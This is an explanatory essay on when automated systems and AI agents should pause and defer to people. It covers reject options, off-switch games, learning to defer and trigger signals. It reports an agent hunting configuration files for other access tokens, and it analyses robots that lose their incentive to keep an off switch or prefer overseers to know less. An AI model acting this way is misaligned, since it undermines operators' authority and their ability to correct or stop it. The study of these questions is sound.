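# When an automated system pauses and a person decides: dividing the work of human-in-the-loop oversight

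## What is a pause trigger, and what is an indeterminate state?

In human-in-the-loop oversight, an automated system carries out a task and a person decides some of the cases that come up. In one common form, the system stops when it cannot settle a case and waits for a person to decide. Engineers have built versions of this into self-driving cars, aircraft, nuclear plants, stock exchanges, medical screening and, most recently, AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as running commands or sending messages.

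Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the company's coding agent to "cancel my job", a program running on a shared computer cluster. The agent listed the jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The user may have meant another job, and the one it picked may have belonged to someone else. Suppose the list holds two nearly identical names, train-v2 and train-v2b. A system that handles this well detects the problem, pauses, hands the case off, gets it resolved and resumes.

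A pause trigger is a rule, score or judgement that makes an automated system stop and seek a decision before going on. It is meant to detect an indeterminate state, a situation in which the system's information, instructions or authority do not settle whether to proceed or refuse. In this case, the trigger could be as simple as "more than one job matches".

To pause, the system has to hold the delete command, which it can do only if software stands between the agent's request and its effect. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026), a design for monitoring AI agents, separates the points where software can hold an operation from those where it can only watch, since a warning that arrives after the deletion can't prevent it. The system also needs a safe state, a condition in which waiting for an answer does no harm. Letting two jobs run for another ten minutes wastes a little electricity,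 but if one of them is overwriting a colleague's files, waiting also does damage. Finally, the system needs a fallback, which is what it does if no answer arrives in time. For example, it could leave both jobs alone.

The hand-off transfers the paused case to an operator, along with its information and the power to decide it. The operator is whoever receives and resolves such cases, whether an employee, a driver or, as here, the agent's own user. The operator resolves a case by approving, refusing, changing or answering it, or by passing it on, perhaps to the owner of train-v2b. The system then resumes with permission only for what the operator decided. Ferrando points out that a monitor may be unable to tell approval for one task from approval for another unless something ties the approval to its task.

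Oversight can fail through false alarms and misses. A false alarm is a pause in a case where continuing would have been fine, as when the agent had the right job and the user has to answer a needless question. A miss is a case that should have been stopped and was not. The trigger can miss by never firing, and the person can miss by clicking yes beside the wrong name. Automation bias and approval fatigue make the person's misses more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output or proposal without enough checking. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with answering many similar requests, and Anthropic describes it in users who click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely. Every deferral, in which a system leaves a case to a person instead of deciding it, therefore uses some of that person's limited attention.

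### Four kinds of pause

An approval gate is a pause triggered by the type of action, regardless of how confident the system is. Claude Code, the agent in the incident, has such gates by default and asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. A gate on deletions would trigger a pause whether the cluster held one matching job or twenty, and the request might look much the same each time.

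A pause on low confidence compares a number with a threshold, so the choice of number matters. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the language model output two scores at every step. One is its confidence that the next action moves the task forward. The other measures how underspecified the request is, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing), and when it reaches the threshold, the program replaces the chosen action with a request for clarification. Matsnev separates the scores because a single one mixes two situations. A shopping agent may report low confidence because the shop stocks many similar products, or because the customer wrote "find me a shirt" and gave no size or colour. Matsnev argues that the agent should proceed cautiously in the first situation and request clarification in the second. On the cluster, a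 single score could also be misleadingly high, since the wrong job might have a near-perfect name match.

Some pauses follow a failed check. Separate software tests the proposed action against a rule, for instance that only a job's owner may cancel it. Claude Code's auto mode works roughly this way: a second model examines the riskier actions before they run. When an action is denied, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks the user. If there is no user to ask, it shuts the process down. A failed check may therefore end in a refusal or a retry, and it becomes a pause only when the case waits for a person.

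The last kind is a question from the agent itself, which can choose to ask just as it can choose to search or edit. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, note that Claude Code has a tool for asking questions called AskUserQuestion. The agent's question can name both jobs and ask which one, while a generic gate offers only yes or no. But the agent won't ask if it doesn't notice the gap. Asking also doesn't have to stop all work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer while a question is pending, and that withdraw the question if a search of existing records finds the answer first.

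### Where indeterminate states come from

"The system was unsure" covers at least six different troubles, and they need different cures. All six can arise from the same three-word instruction.

| Cause | On the cluster | What more computation can do | What a person may have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | The job list shows no owners | Remove the gap, if some record names the owner | The fact, if no record holds it |
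| Ambiguous instructions | Two names fit "my job" | Narrow the choice from context | What the user meant |
| Contradictory instructions | The user wants the job gone; the team's notes forbid cancelling anything before Friday | Find the clash, and apply a rule of precedence if there is one | Which instruction gives way |
| Situation outside the system's competence | The cluster runs scheduling software the agent handles badly | Often remove it, with documentation, a trial run or a stronger model | Skill |
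| Missing authority | The right job belongs to a colleague | Find a permission that already exists | A new permission |
| Conflict between values | Cancelling frees the machine for an urgent study and destroys three days of a colleague's results | Set out the consequences | The choice, from someone entitled to make it |

Trinh and colleagues studied the first three causes. They took 300 programming and database tasks, and trained annotators removed or obscured several pieces of information in each, 1,131 in all. Of these gaps, 42% were missing information, such as a question about "quick pit stops" that didn't give the duration that counts as quick. Another 36% were ambiguous requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", which includes different countries for different users. The remaining 22% were contradictions, such as a request for figures on northern California schools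 that went on to name southern ones. These shares reflect the benchmark's design and are little guide to how often each kind occurs in ordinary work. A gap qualified only if an agent could neither find nor guess the answer. The reference models could pass a task at most 5% of the time without a way to ask, and at least one had to pass close to 90% of the time with every answer supplied. The models could therefore do the tasks once they had the answers, but more work would not have produced those answers.

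Many of these gaps are also not visible at the start. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since superseded, asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written task. Questions about contradictions fell least without database access, probably because both halves of a contradiction often appear in the request. A trigger that checks the instruction only once, before work begins, will tend to catch contradictions but overlook missing facts.

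A short proof by Ferrando explains why thinking longer fails on some of these cases. If two histories look identical to a monitor but call for different answers, no monitor with that view can be right about both. Suppose one user means train-v2, another means train-v2b, and both type "cancel my job". If nothing else in the agent's view differs, it has the same evidence in both cases, and extra reasoning only goes over that evidence again. Reasoning can improve the odds of a guess (perhaps one job has been failing all morning), and it can lead the agent to look somewhere new, which changes the view. But if only the user knows which job they mean, the agent has to ask. It can also refuse to delete anything, which Ferrando notes keeps a gate safe but blocks some requests that were fine.

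Whether an uncertainty is removable thus depends on what the system can do about it. Statisticians commonly divide uncertainty into a part that more knowledge would reduce and an irreducible part. In *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that this division changes in conversation. The uncertainty in an underspecified question is irreducible for a program that can only answer, but becomes reducible if the program can ask for clarification.

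An agent may know everything relevant and still lack the authority to act. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A working token would have solved the technical problem, but finding one would not have authorised the agent to use a credential issued for another purpose. Anthropic found the same confusion in its checking model. In most of the misses it examined, the model had correctly recognised the danger but then accepted something that only resembled consent. "Clean up the PR", an instruction to tidy a proposed code change, does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history. For the same reason, Ferrando does not accept a language model's statement that an action is approved as evidence of approval. A program can look up a permission, but only someone with the relevant power can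 grant one, and being knowledgeable does not give a person that power.

Conflicts between values also go to a person who is entitled to choose, but they are harder to detect because they can arise even when nothing is missing and no rule has failed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists as an open question how an agent can reliably detect that a choice depends on the user's preferences, and pause.

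### The third verdict

Computer science has a precise version of "neither yes nor no" in runtime verification, the practice of checking a program against a rule while the program runs. A monitor can check only the part of the run that has happened so far, and the run could continue in many ways. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) therefore defines three verdicts: true if every possible continuation satisfies the rule, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise.

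Their example is the rule that no thread (a strand of work that runs in parallel) in a C++ program may start before the program has finished initialising. If the log opens with "initialised", the verdict is true, and nothing later can change it. If it opens with "thread started", the verdict is false, even if the program initialises later. If the log so far contains neither event, the verdict is inconclusive. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to give this last log one of the other two, so "no violation yet" would look the same as either "no violation possible" or a violation.

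The verdict depends on the observer as well as the program. According to the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), it reflects whether the observer knows enough from the observations so far to decide, so a monitor with a better view may reach a verdict on a run that another monitor cannot decide. Some rules stay undecided however long anyone watches. One example is "Every request eventually gets a reply", because a missing reply may still come and a later request may go unanswered. Bauer and colleagues call the beginning of a run "ugly" when no continuation of it can produce a verdict of true or false. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) proposes replacing the hard verdict with a probabilistic prediction and a confidence score, which brings back the question of how much confidence is enough.

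A pause is only one possible response to an inconclusive verdict. In the C++ example, a healthy program normally gets an inconclusive verdict in its first moments, and the right response is to let it run; a system that stopped at every such verdict would never get as far as initialising. Bauer and colleagues confine runtime verification to detection and leave the response to other parts of the system. Ferrando's design also separates detection from response. Each monitor's output becomes permit, reject, inconclusive or error, and a policy chosen by the people deploying the agent determines what follows. When a required monitor has given no usable verdict, a fail-open policy lets the operation go ahead, while a fail-closed policy blocks it where possible. The same inconclusive verdict on train-v2 could lead to a deletion at one company and a question to the user at another.

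Lev Goukassian, a software developer, has proposed Ternary Moral Logic, which adds a third state to ethical decisions by AI, so that a system can proceed (+1), pause (0) or refuse (−1). Goukassian's 2025 article, *The Code That Could Save Lives*, includes sample code that computes a complexity score from factors such as the number of people affected and whether the action is reversible. If the score is above 0.7, the system pauses. Otherwise it refuses if the action violates core principles, and proceeds if not. Because the complexity test comes first, an action that is both complicated and plainly wrong leads to a pause rather than a refusal. The specification is most definite about records. Under the rule "No Log = No Action", the project's website, *Ternary Moral Logic*, bars any action for which the system has not first written a verified log entry. The specification is much less definite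 about the pause. According to one passage on the site, the pause never halts execution, but according to another, it halts execution until a human authorises the next step. On a companion page, the system takes a predefined safe action, such as keeping a car in its lane and slowing down, while it notifies people. Goukassian reports that harmful decisions fell from 28% to 9% over 1,000 test scenarios, but the article does not describe the scenarios or the system used for comparison, so the figure is hard to assess. Adding a third state for hard cases does not settle when a system should enter that state or how it should leave. The article gives no derivation for the 0.7 threshold, and its sample code calls for a human decision only when severity exceeds 0.8. Below that, the code displays a notice and returns no decision.

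### Four stages of a task

It is easier to say who does what during a pause if the task is divided into more than the machine's part and the person's part. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages that designers can automate separately, each to a greater or lesser degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the action out. On the cluster, the agent acquires information when it lists the jobs and analyses it when it compares names and owners. Someone selects train-v2, and the agent issues the delete command.

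In these terms, the typical pause moves the third stage to a person and leaves the other three with the machine. This transfers less control than it seems to, because the operator can choose only from the list the agent compiled. If the agent's query left out a third job, the operator cannot pick it. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and here the operator's task has changed from finding a job to judging the agent's shortlist.

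Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether frameworks like this model, which grade automation by level, predict how people perform in complex workplaces or give designers of highly automated systems useful direction. Their objection applies to using the levels to decide how much to automate. The four stages can still name the parts of the work, and a designer who uses them has to say whether the operator on the cluster receives the full job list, the agent's comparison of names, or only a delete command to approve.

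## When should a machine stop and ask instead of acting?

Asking takes the operator's time, and the operator may answer wrongly. Acting without asking risks a mistake the operator would have caught. Deciding when to pause means comparing these drawbacks. The basic method for doing so comes from early work on machines that read print.

### Chow's reject option

*An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) considers machines that read characters distorted by poor printing or by noise in the device. Such a machine can name the character or reject it, meaning decline to classify it. Chow assigned a penalty to each outcome and looked for the decisions with the lowest expected penalty.

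In the simplest version, a correct reading has no penalty, a wrong one has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of c. If the machine's best guess is right with probability p, guessing has an expected penalty of 1 − p. The machine should therefore reject the character whenever 1 − p is greater than c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) applies the rule, as Chow restated it in 1970, to a choice between two classes. With c = 0.2, the machine answers "positive" if the probability of positive is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. The machine doesn't need the exact probability, only which side of each threshold it falls on, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer. Even that is difficult. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is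 optimal only for a machine that knows the true probabilities, and no real machine does.

Chow also considered the goal of making as few errors as possible at a given rejection rate. This suits an office whose staff can handle at most fifty cases a day. If all mistakes are equally serious, the machine sends staff the fifty cases where its answer is most likely to be wrong, and nobody has to decide how bad a rejection is compared with an error.

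### Adding a person who makes mistakes

A fixed price for rejection hides what happens to the case afterwards. In the cluster example, the paused deletion goes to a user, who may pick the wrong job. Suppose that asking costs c in time and delay, a wrong action costs L, and the person is wrong with probability e. If the machine acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the expected cost is c + eL. Asking is cheaper when (1 − p)L > c + eL. Dividing by L gives the rule:

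**ask when 1 − p > c/L + e**

With c = 2 and e = 0.05, the confidence below which the machine should ask depends on the stakes as follows.

| Cost of a mistake (L) | Ask below this confidence | The same, if the person never erred |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.948 | 0.998 |
| 10,000 | 0.9498 | 0.9998 |

As the stakes rise, the burden of asking becomes small relative to the harm from a mistake, so the term c/L shrinks towards zero. The term e stays the same, because a mistake by the person does as much harm as the same mistake by the machine. The threshold therefore rises towards 1 − e, here 0.95, and never reaches 1. Once a mistake is harmful enough, the decision depends only on whether the person or the machine is less likely to make one.

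It can be better for a machine to act without asking even when the decision is important, contrary to the common intuition that such decisions should always go to a person. Suppose a mistake would mean a loss of 1,000, and the machine is right 99% of the time while the person is right 95% of the time. Acting then has an expected loss of 10, while asking has an expected loss of 52, made up of 2 for the question and 50 for the person's own mistakes. Some decisions are also too small to ask about, however unsure the machine is. With these numbers, if a mistake would mean a loss of less than about 4.4, even choosing between two options by coin toss has a lower expected loss than asking.

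The error rate e has to be the person's rate on the cases the machine would pass on, which may be very different from their average. A person who is wrong 5% of the time overall could be wrong on 1% of the easy nine-tenths of cases and 41% of the hard tenth. If the same tenth is also hard for the machine, which gets 30% of it wrong, the formula with e = 0.05 recommends asking. At L = 1,000, however, the average loss on those cases is 412 from asking and 300 from acting. When the same cases are hard for both, the machine pauses most where the person is least useful, and the better response may be a second opinion, more information or no action at all. If instead the person finds the machine's hard cases easy, the average understates the value of asking. An operator's average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether a pause trigger is worth having.

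The formula also treats the person only as a source of correct answers, so it doesn't cover pauses to get permission, such as before cancelling a colleague's job.

### Doing nothing, asking and acting

Chow's machine had been given a character to read, but an assistant often has to work out whether anyone wants its help, so doing nothing is also an option. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) set out a rule for this situation using LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. A text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability p that the user wanted to open the calendar or make an appointment. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

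Horvitz assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each outcome, which depends on whether the program acts, asks or does nothing and on whether the user wants the action. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected value of acting is p times the value of a wanted action plus (1 − p) times the value of an unwanted one. The program calculates the expected values of asking and doing nothing in the same way, then picks the choice with the highest expected value.

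Suppose doing the right thing is worth 1, doing the wrong thing is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.8 whether or not the user wanted help. If p is the probability that the user wants help, acting has an expected value of p and doing nothing has an expected value of 1 − p. The program should do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8. These are the same cut-offs as in the two-class version of Chow's rule with c = 0.2, because asking is worth 0.2 less than doing the right thing without asking. If the user is busy and a question is worth only 0.6, the program should ask only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. If a question is worth less than 0.5, the program should never ask.

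Horvitz's version is more flexible because the values can differ from each other and change with the context. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted window is then more disruptive, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because missing out on wanted help then does more harm. LookOut could also do less when its confidence was low. If it could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user, so a wrong guess did little harm.

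LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that doing so implicitly assumes a set of values, and it is often informative to work them out. Suppose a company sets its agent to ask below 90% confidence, a question costs 2, and the operators err 5% of the time. By the formula above, 0.1 = 2/L + 0.05, so the company is treating every mistake as if it cost 40. That may be about right for a misfiled document but far too low for a deleted database.

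### Learning where the person does better

A single error rate e describes a person only crudely. A radiologist, for example, may be excellent at one kind of image and mediocre at another, and a better trigger would account for this. David Madras and colleagues proposed a method for doing so in 2018, called learning to defer. The machine trains on past cases that include both the person's decisions and the correct answers, and it learns how to decide cases and which ones to leave to the person. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag supplied a training objective that leads to the best division of cases, given enough data and a flexible enough model. If there is no penalty for asking, the best division assigns each case to the machine or the person, whichever is more likely to be right about it.

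Training a machine to work with a particular person lets it specialise, which adding a threshold to a finished machine does not. Suppose half the cases are of kind A and half of kind B, and the person is right on 70% of A and 95% of B. A machine trained alone might reach 85% on both. If it leaves B to the person, the pair gets 90% right. A machine trained to work with this person doesn't need to be accurate on B and might reach 92% on A, which brings the pair to 93.5%, even though the machine would look worse if tested alone.

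The method needs records of the person's decisions on many cases, and it fits the machine to that person. If a new colleague who is weak on B takes over, the machine can't compensate because it has no skill at B. The trained division of work also goes out of date if the person's performance changes, for instance because they no longer see any easy cases.

*Learning to defer* in this form also assumes that the person's answer is final. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) drops that assumption. Its system pays for an expert's answer and may then correct it before using it, for example if the expert tends to overestimate. The system has to learn which answers are worth paying for while it is still learning how to correct them. The paper proves a bound on the total loss from badly chosen questions and wrong predictions during this learning. The proof assumes that one fixed relationship describes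 the best correction for each expert, so it doesn't cover an expert who tires during a shift unless the system's information about each case reflects the tiredness. Correcting an answer makes sense when the expert is estimating a quantity, but much less when the operator is stating a preference or refusing permission.

### The off-switch game

In all the methods so far, a designer decides when the machine should defer. A machine that chooses its own actions to reach a goal might choose not to defer. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when such a machine would have its own incentive to let a person decide.

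In their model, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain how much a possible action is worth to them. It can act at once without asking the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If it acts, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it waits, a person who always judges correctly allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The difference of 4 is the expected loss that the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better if the robot is even slightly unsure whether the action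 is good or bad. They compare this to a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value, because the robot learns from the person's choice whether the action was good.

Suppose the judge errs at rate ε on both good and bad actions. The good action goes ahead with probability 1 − ε and the bad one with probability ε, so waiting is worth 8(1 − ε) − 4ε, or 8 − 12ε. This beats acting alone only if ε is below 1/3. If the judge decides by coin toss, waiting is worth 2. If the operator approves everything, it is worth 4, the same as if the robot had never asked, before counting the time spent. An approval step with a fatigued operator can therefore add nothing, even though it looks like oversight.

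Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the benefit of waiting is

**σ² × (how strongly the person's approval responds to the action's value) − |μ| × (the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess)**

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's sensitivity to what is good for them. The second is the robot's expected loss if the override came at random. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler doesn't know, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

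*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of normal distributions, which it calls unrealistic, and characterises the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The choice depends on only five statistics.

The main objection to the approach is that the robot loses its reason to defer as it becomes certain. If the robot in the example becomes certain that the action is worth +10, acting gives 10 and waiting gives 10(1 − ε), so any chance ε of human error makes waiting worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of the person's preferences will defer only to a perfectly rational person. But a robot can be certain and wrong, and that is when an off switch is needed most. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that learns the person's preferences from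 what the person communicates. If the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain, so the paper advises against building AI systems on learning models that ignore uncertainty.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from, so making a robot permanently unsure doesn't solve the problem. They also note that the person is the robot's only source of information in the model. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

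These results are a reason to keep some pause triggers outside the agent's own reasoning, such as an approval gate that the agent can't switch off.

### When the machine knows something the person does not

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that deference can fail even when the person is perfectly rational and the robot shares the person's goals.

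Their example is about deleting files. A person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the person knows which. An AI assistant has obtained some code for the deletion, which works only on the old version (legacy code) or only on the new one (modern code), and the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

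| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, a person on version 1.0 can't tell which code is waiting. They refuse, because the average of +3 for legacy code and −5 for modern code is negative. A person on version 2.0 approves, and the expected value is 1. The expected value rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code does little damage when it fails, and if the assistant asked about it, a person on version 1.0 would refuse and lose the +3.

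Garber and colleagues then tested whether giving the person more information or letting the assistant send short messages would lead to more deference. If the person knows everything that the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss. Otherwise, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always defers when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the full number, the assistant does best by running one type of code without asking, and the expected value rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send short messages can also reduce deference. For any limit on the number of possible messages, the researchers construct a case in which the assistant always asks under that limit but hardly ever asks when allowed one more possible message.

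The results depend on how much the machine tells the person when it asks. If the assistant in the first example can say "this is modern code", the person can approve exactly the right combinations, and always asking is worth 2, more than any strategy without the message. In a familiar opposite case, an AI agent shows the operator a command but not what it has found out. The operator is then like the person on version 1.0, who refuses good actions for lack of information. An agent trained on outcomes could then learn that asking doesn't improve them.

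Garber and colleagues assume that human feedback is free and that there is only one decision. They also consider a less sophisticated person, who infers nothing from the fact that the assistant has asked. With such a person, more information can reduce the expected value, so the assistant has a reason to prefer that the person know less.

### Avoiding irreversible mistakes by asking for help

A system that learns as it works can make mistakes that can't be undone. Most learning algorithms rely on trial and error, which is unacceptable when an error could be fatal, as in surgery. Asking a person lets the system learn about such actions without trying them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) investigates how often the system needs to ask.

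At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action carries some chance of catastrophe (irreparable harm), and the agent has to get through every step without one. This is far stricter than performing well on average. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per step leaves a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps and a less than 0.01% chance of getting through 10,000.

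Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks about a share of its decisions that shrinks towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. The agent never asks in most sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over many steps the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls towards zero.

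Two assumptions change the result. The first, called local generalisation, is that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, where the difference in risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. The agent keeps a running estimate of the mentor's policy and, at each step, computes the action that the estimate recommends. It looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If none is close enough, it asks and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it follows its estimate. It also asks at random occasionally to improve the estimate. Learning the policy keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. Plaut and colleagues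 prove that, as the number of steps grows, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks go to zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also accomplish something, in environments where a bad move can permanently rule out good outcomes. The agent's regret (the total reward it loses compared with the mentor) and the number of questions it asks both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Both grow more slowly than T, so the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient.

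How quickly the questions become less frequent depends heavily on n. If we ignore the constants in the formula, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions when n = 1, or 3% of the steps. The share rises to 53% when n = 10 and 93% when n = 100. These figures show how the bound scales and don't predict any real system's behaviour, but few real situations can be described with one number, as n = 1 requires. The 2025 paper calls the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and says the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It suggests that starting the agent with existing data could reduce the questions considerably.

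The other assumptions are demanding too. The agent needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has built one. The mentor has to be available at every step, answer before the agent acts, and follow the same policy on the last question as on the first, with no approval fatigue. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent that matches a careless mentor is careless too.

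In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor to ask and can only act or abstain. Abstaining is always safe, while acting can bring a limited gain or an unlimited loss. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. They also prove that no algorithm can learn safely if every situation is far from what the agent knows, because abstaining reveals nothing about what would have happened. Their own algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and only where the evidence so far doesn't show that acting is harmful. This is a plausible model for an agent whose operator is asleep, as long as doing nothing is safe, which it isn't for a car in the middle of a motorway.

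### A simpler rule for AI agents

*A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication from agents to people, uses simple rules. The agent contacts a person if the confidence score of its next action falls below a preset threshold, if the action is irreversible, such as deleting a database or transferring money, or if the agent is stuck in a loop or has used up its allowed number of reasoning steps.

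Any one condition is enough for the machine to ask, and the rule does not include the person's error rate or the burden of asking. The table compares this rule, at a confidence threshold of 0.9, with the section's earlier formula, again with c = 2 and e = 0.05.

| Action | Confidence | Cost of a mistake | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of asking | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a scratch file | 0.60 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | Ask |
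| Edit a shared report | 0.92 | 100 | 8 | 7 | Act |
| Delete a database, fairly sure | 0.80 | 1,000 | 200 | 52 | Ask |
| Delete a database, almost sure | 0.99 | 1,000 | 10 | 52 | Ask |

The two agree only on the third row. In the first row, the simple rule asks an unnecessary question about something trivial, because its confidence threshold is the same whatever the stakes. In the second, it allows an action that was slightly worth checking. A designer could correct both errors by setting a lower threshold for minor mistakes and a higher one for serious mistakes, which requires only a rough estimate of how serious each kind is.

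The last row is harder to dismiss as an error. Under the formula, deleting the database without asking is the better choice, but this assumes the agent is right 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence. If it is right only 90% of the time, acting has an expected loss of 100, much more than asking. With these numbers, asking about the deletion is better whenever the agent's true accuracy is below 94.8%. A gate on irreversible actions therefore protects against an overconfident agent, which a threshold on the agent's own confidence can't do. The limit on reasoning steps gives similar protection, since an agent can report high confidence at every step of a loop.

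## What signals can set off a pause, and how often are they wrong?

The rules in the previous section all need an input, such as the probability that an action is right or a label marking it as irreversible. The system must infer this input from what it can observe, and its errors cause false alarms and misses. Designers use six main kinds of signal. The table shows which indeterminate states each can catch and gives an example, from the cluster, of a case it would miss.

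| Signal | What triggers the pause | What it can catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of action types | The action matches a listed tool, command or file path | Missing authority, for actions someone thought to list | A permitted command aimed at a colleague's job |
| Validation check | The action breaks a rule that software can test | Missing details and clashes with written rules | A valid delete command with the wrong job name |
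| Confidence score | The estimated chance of success is below a threshold | Tasks beyond the system's competence, and ambiguity if the score covers the request | A gap that the agent hasn't noticed |
| Disagreement between samples | Repeated attempts propose different actions | Ambiguity and shaky competence | The same wrong job chosen every time |
| Unfamiliar input | The case is unlike past cases, or resembles past failures | Tasks beyond the system's competence | A routine request from someone without permission |
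| Second model | Another model judges the action harmful or unauthorised | Missing authority and vague instructions | Harm that doesn't show in the information it receives |

None of these signals tests for a conflict between values. Such a conflict leads to a pause only if the action also triggers one of the signals, for instance because deletions are on a list of actions that require a pause.

### Lists and validation checks

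The simplest signal to compute is a match against a list of patterns written in advance. Software checks each command against the list, then allows it, blocks it or pauses. The result is predictable, but many rules can't be written as patterns. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language with the program's built-in permission controls. The controls covered an estimated 16.6% of the rules according to an automated classifier, and human annotators' labels suggested that the true share was lower. For example, the controls don't cover "Never commit secrets" because permission patterns don't inspect what a file contains.

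Lists can also be too strict. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that decide which permissions an agent needs for each task. A small specialised model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku did so in 11%. People loosen lists that interrupt them too often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written their own rules to allow shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules allowed any command, or any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

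Validation checks test whether an action is well formed and consistent with known facts. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) describes checks that a tool call has all its required fields and that each value is of an allowed type. These checks take little computation and catch many errors by small models. However, they would not catch a command to delete the wrong job: "delete train-v2" and "delete train-v2b" would both pass, because both jobs exist.

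### Confidence, disagreement and unfamiliar inputs

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 80% of the actions scored at 80% succeed. A useful trigger also needs scores that differ between successes and failures. An agent that succeeds on 35% of its tasks and reports 35% every time is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold would pause either all of its tasks or none.

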